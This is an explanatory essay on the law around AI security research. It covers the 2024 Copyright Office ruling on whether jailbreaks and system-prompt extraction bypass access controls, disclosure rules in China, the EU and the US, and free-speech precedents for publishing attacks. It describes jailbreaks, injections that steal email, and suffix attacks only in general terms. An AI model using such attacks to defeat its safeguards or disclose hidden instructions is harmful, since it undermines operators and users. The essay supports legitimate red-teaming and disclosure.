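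It also isn't clear how much AI research counts as security research. An injection that steals email clearly exposes a security flaw, but a jailbreak that makes a model write racist jokes might not. In January 2026, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quoted Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, as saying that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance, and wrote its own safe harbor partly because it had received none. The department had earlier announced that it was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

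Longpre and colleagues say that the threat of a lawsuit is "not theoretical". Their AI example is the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged in its defense that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. This shows that a company with something at stake may describe hostile testing as hacking. But making that allegation in defense is quite different from suing an academic who reported a jailbreak.

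### The copyright decision of 2024

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the public can request exemptions. In June 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked for one to study bias in generative AI, and academics and the Hacking Policy Council then proposed broadening it to cover research on AI "trustworthiness". In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the exemption, mainly because she didn't think the section applied to the research.

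She considered logins, account bans and rate limits. A login system controls access, so breaking into one could violate the section. But a banned researcher who opens another account logs in with valid credentials, and most federal trial courts that have considered the question don't count that as bypassing. Rate limits restrict how quickly someone can send requests, but they don't control access, and a program that waits longer between requests is arguably complying with them.

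The remaining barrier consists of the safeguards that jailbreaks are meant to defeat: filters, hidden instructions and the model's own training. The Register pointed out that users don't need a password or anything similar to get past them, since a nearly infinite variety of prompts already works. A jailbreak prompt may defeat a safeguard's purpose, but the system doesn't seem to process it differently from any other prompt. One commentator thought the closest case was an attack that adds seemingly random characters to a request, but she doubted that even this would qualify.

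The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these requests, agreed about accounts and rate limits but not about all jailbreaks. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions could violate the section, because the company had trained the model not to reveal them. This is more plausibly a violation than an ordinary jailbreak is, because the instructions are a text that somebody wrote and might own. Someone who publishes extracted instructions may also face an ordinary copyright claim.

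The two offices also disagreed about the evidence of a chilling effect. NTIA accepted researchers' statements that fear of the section had affected their work. The Register wanted examples of research abandoned because of it, and found none. She considered the Ernie study and Southen's bans, but attributed the harm to companies' control of their own systems, which an exemption wouldn't change. NTIA replied that the law could add to a researcher's fears because breaking a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating the section, which is plausible but isn't an example of abandoned research.

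The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called this a partial win in its article on the Hacking Policy Council's part in the proceeding. A researcher who receives a threatening letter about a jailbreak can now cite the Register's analysis. An exemption might even have hurt people it didn't cover by implying that they needed one. But a court could disagree with the Register, who based her analysis on what she called a thin record.

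### Liability for publishing

These laws mostly concern what a researcher does to a system, so she can be liable for a test that she never publishes. If she does publish, her paper can be close to a written admission that she broke the company's terms, because it may give the dates, number of attempts and method of the test. By contrast, a journalist who only receives the finished attack string and prints it, without ever having opened an account, hasn't tested anything or accepted any terms.

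Few US laws apply to publication itself. The CFAA prohibits trafficking in passwords and similar information, but only with intent to defraud. Section 1201 also bans offering the public tools designed mainly to bypass access controls, and the exemptions granted every three years don't cover that ban. If the Register is right that jailbreak prompts don't bypass such controls, a program that writes them isn't a prohibited tool. On NTIA's view, a program built to extract hidden instructions might be prohibited. Publishing openly usually avoids the need for an export license.

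The ban on tools has interfered with publication before. In 2001 the recording industry warned a group led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, that it could face legal action if it presented a paper on defeating watermarks in digital music. The group withdrew the paper from a workshop in April and went to court. The industry then said it did not intend to sue, and the group presented its work at another conference in August. The threat delayed the presentation by about four months, though no court ever ruled that publication was illegal.

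Contracts restrict researchers more often than laws do. Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks requires a nondisclosure agreement, and a researcher who breaks such an agreement can be sued for publishing even if her testing was authorized. If she signed no such agreement but loses a safe harbor by publishing early, the company would still have to show that her testing broke a contract or a law.

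### China, the European Union and the United States

Of the three systems compared here, China's is the strictest on researchers who find flaws. Its *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since September 2021, prohibit anyone from publishing a flaw in a network product before the maker provides a fix. Anyone who thinks it necessary to publish earlier must consult the maker and report to two ministries, which assess the request.

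The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts its duties on manufacturers. If attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in a product, the manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. These reporting duties begin on September 11, 2026. Manufacturers must also have a policy for coordinated disclosure. Researchers may report flaws to the authorities voluntarily, and the act doesn't restrict what they publish.

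President Trump ordered a US clearinghouse for software flaws in his executive order of June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The Treasury runs it with the National Security Agency and other bodies, and companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, confirms them and helps distribute patches.

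| | China's 2021 regulations | EU Cyber Resilience Act | US executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Makers of products, and anyone who publishes a flaw | Manufacturers, importers and distributors | Federal agencies |
| Publication before a fix | Prohibited without consultation and official review | Not restricted for researchers | Not restricted |
| Programs for exploiting flaws | No publication of programs made for that purpose | No rule on publication | No rule on publication |
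| What the government receives | A report from the maker within two days of learning of a flaw | Warnings about flaws under active attack | Whatever participants agree to share |
| Unpublished flaws and foreigners | Only the product's maker may receive the details | No restriction | No restriction in the order |

The Chinese rule is hard to apply to prompt injection. If an email assistant counts as a network product, a researcher in Shanghai must wait for the maker to fix the flaw before she publishes, and she could wait indefinitely if only a complete fix counts. She could report an injection to the product's foreign maker, but could not send the unpublished details to a foreign professor or to CERT/CC. The ban on exploit programs would still apply after the fix, when defenders would benefit most from a tool for retesting the product.

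The rule sensibly keeps working attacks away from criminals until users can protect themselves, which a 90-day deadline doesn't guarantee. But it removes the pressure that a deadline puts on a slow company, and it gives the government early information about flaws, which it could use for its own hacking. According to Chinese media, the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months in December 2021 because the company had not promptly told it about Log4Shell, a flaw that an Alibaba engineer had reported to the open-source developers who could fix it.

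The EU's rule restricts researchers much less, but it also protects them less than it may seem to. It applies to products with digital elements, so it may cover an installed assistant but not a chatbot that runs entirely on a website. A jailbreak may not count as a product vulnerability at all. The duty to warn the authorities depends on evidence that someone malicious has exploited the flaw, so a researcher's own test doesn't trigger it. The act also gives researchers no immunity from national hacking laws.

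The American order doesn't mention jailbreaks or the publication of research, but it includes a disclaimer that its section on new models doesn't authorize mandatory licensing for developing, publishing or releasing them. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used its export powers to require a license for access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The disclaimer didn't prevent this because it applies only to the section on new models.

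The other provision directs the attorney general to prioritize cases under the CFAA and other criminal laws against people who use AI to break into computers. It has no exception for research. But it applies only to illegal access and doesn't repeal the 2022 policy, so it shouldn't affect a researcher who tests her own account. Someone who lets an AI agent probe a stranger's system for flaws now has more reason to ask permission first.

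### *Bernstein* and the limits on government censorship

The First Amendment makes it very difficult for the US government to impose a prior restraint, which blocks publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. It doesn't apply to private companies, so researchers can't use it to get a suspended account restored. But it would be the main obstacle to an American law like China's. The closest precedent for technical research is a 1990s lawsuit over encryption.

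Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. The government treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules, and officials told him he needed a license. He sued in 1995. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him 2–1 in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no adequate review by a court.

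The majority's ruling was narrow and did not hold that all software is speech. It isn't binding precedent, because the court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, allowing people to post most encryption source code online if they notified officials. The rehearing never took place, and a trial judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003 after the government said it didn't intend to enforce the disputed rules against Bernstein. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't decide whether the export rules were valid.

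A jailbreak in plain English seems to have a stronger claim to protection than Snuffle did. The judges needed experts to explain what source code communicates, but anyone can read a prompt and learn how the model can be misled. An explanation of why the prompt works is ordinary scientific writing. If officials required a license for either, they would have to define which English sentences were dangerous, which would probably give them the kind of discretion the *Bernstein* majority objected to.

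The counterargument is that the government may regulate instructions for what they do, even if they also express ideas. The dissenting judge in *Bernstein* thought that encryption code was mainly a functional device, and that most people would use it to encrypt things, not to discuss mathematics. An attack string could also be mainly functional, since most readers might copy it without studying it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for decrypting DVDs. The court reasoned that the law was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed.

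*Corley* is a serious problem for anyone who publishes an automated attack tool. It is less of a problem for a researcher who prints a few examples in a paper, because a reader has to understand the examples and decide to use them, while the program in *Corley* needed little more than a click. This difference also depends on the prompt, since a string of seemingly random characters tells a human reader almost nothing and is useful mostly for its effect on the machine, while an injection in ordinary words both instructs the assistant and shows a defender what to look for.

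Text written in plain English can also create legal liability. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. A researcher who warns a company and publishes an attack so that others can defend against it has no such intention, but someone who sells the same attack on a criminal forum, with advice on whose email to steal, probably does.

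The harmful output of a jailbreak has less legal protection than the prompt. A federal law makes it a crime to teach people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them in a violent crime. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, though its author had relied on public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. If a jailbreak produced a workable weapon design that wasn't already public, a court might well stop a researcher from publishing it, but would need a separate reason to stop her from reporting that the model had produced it.
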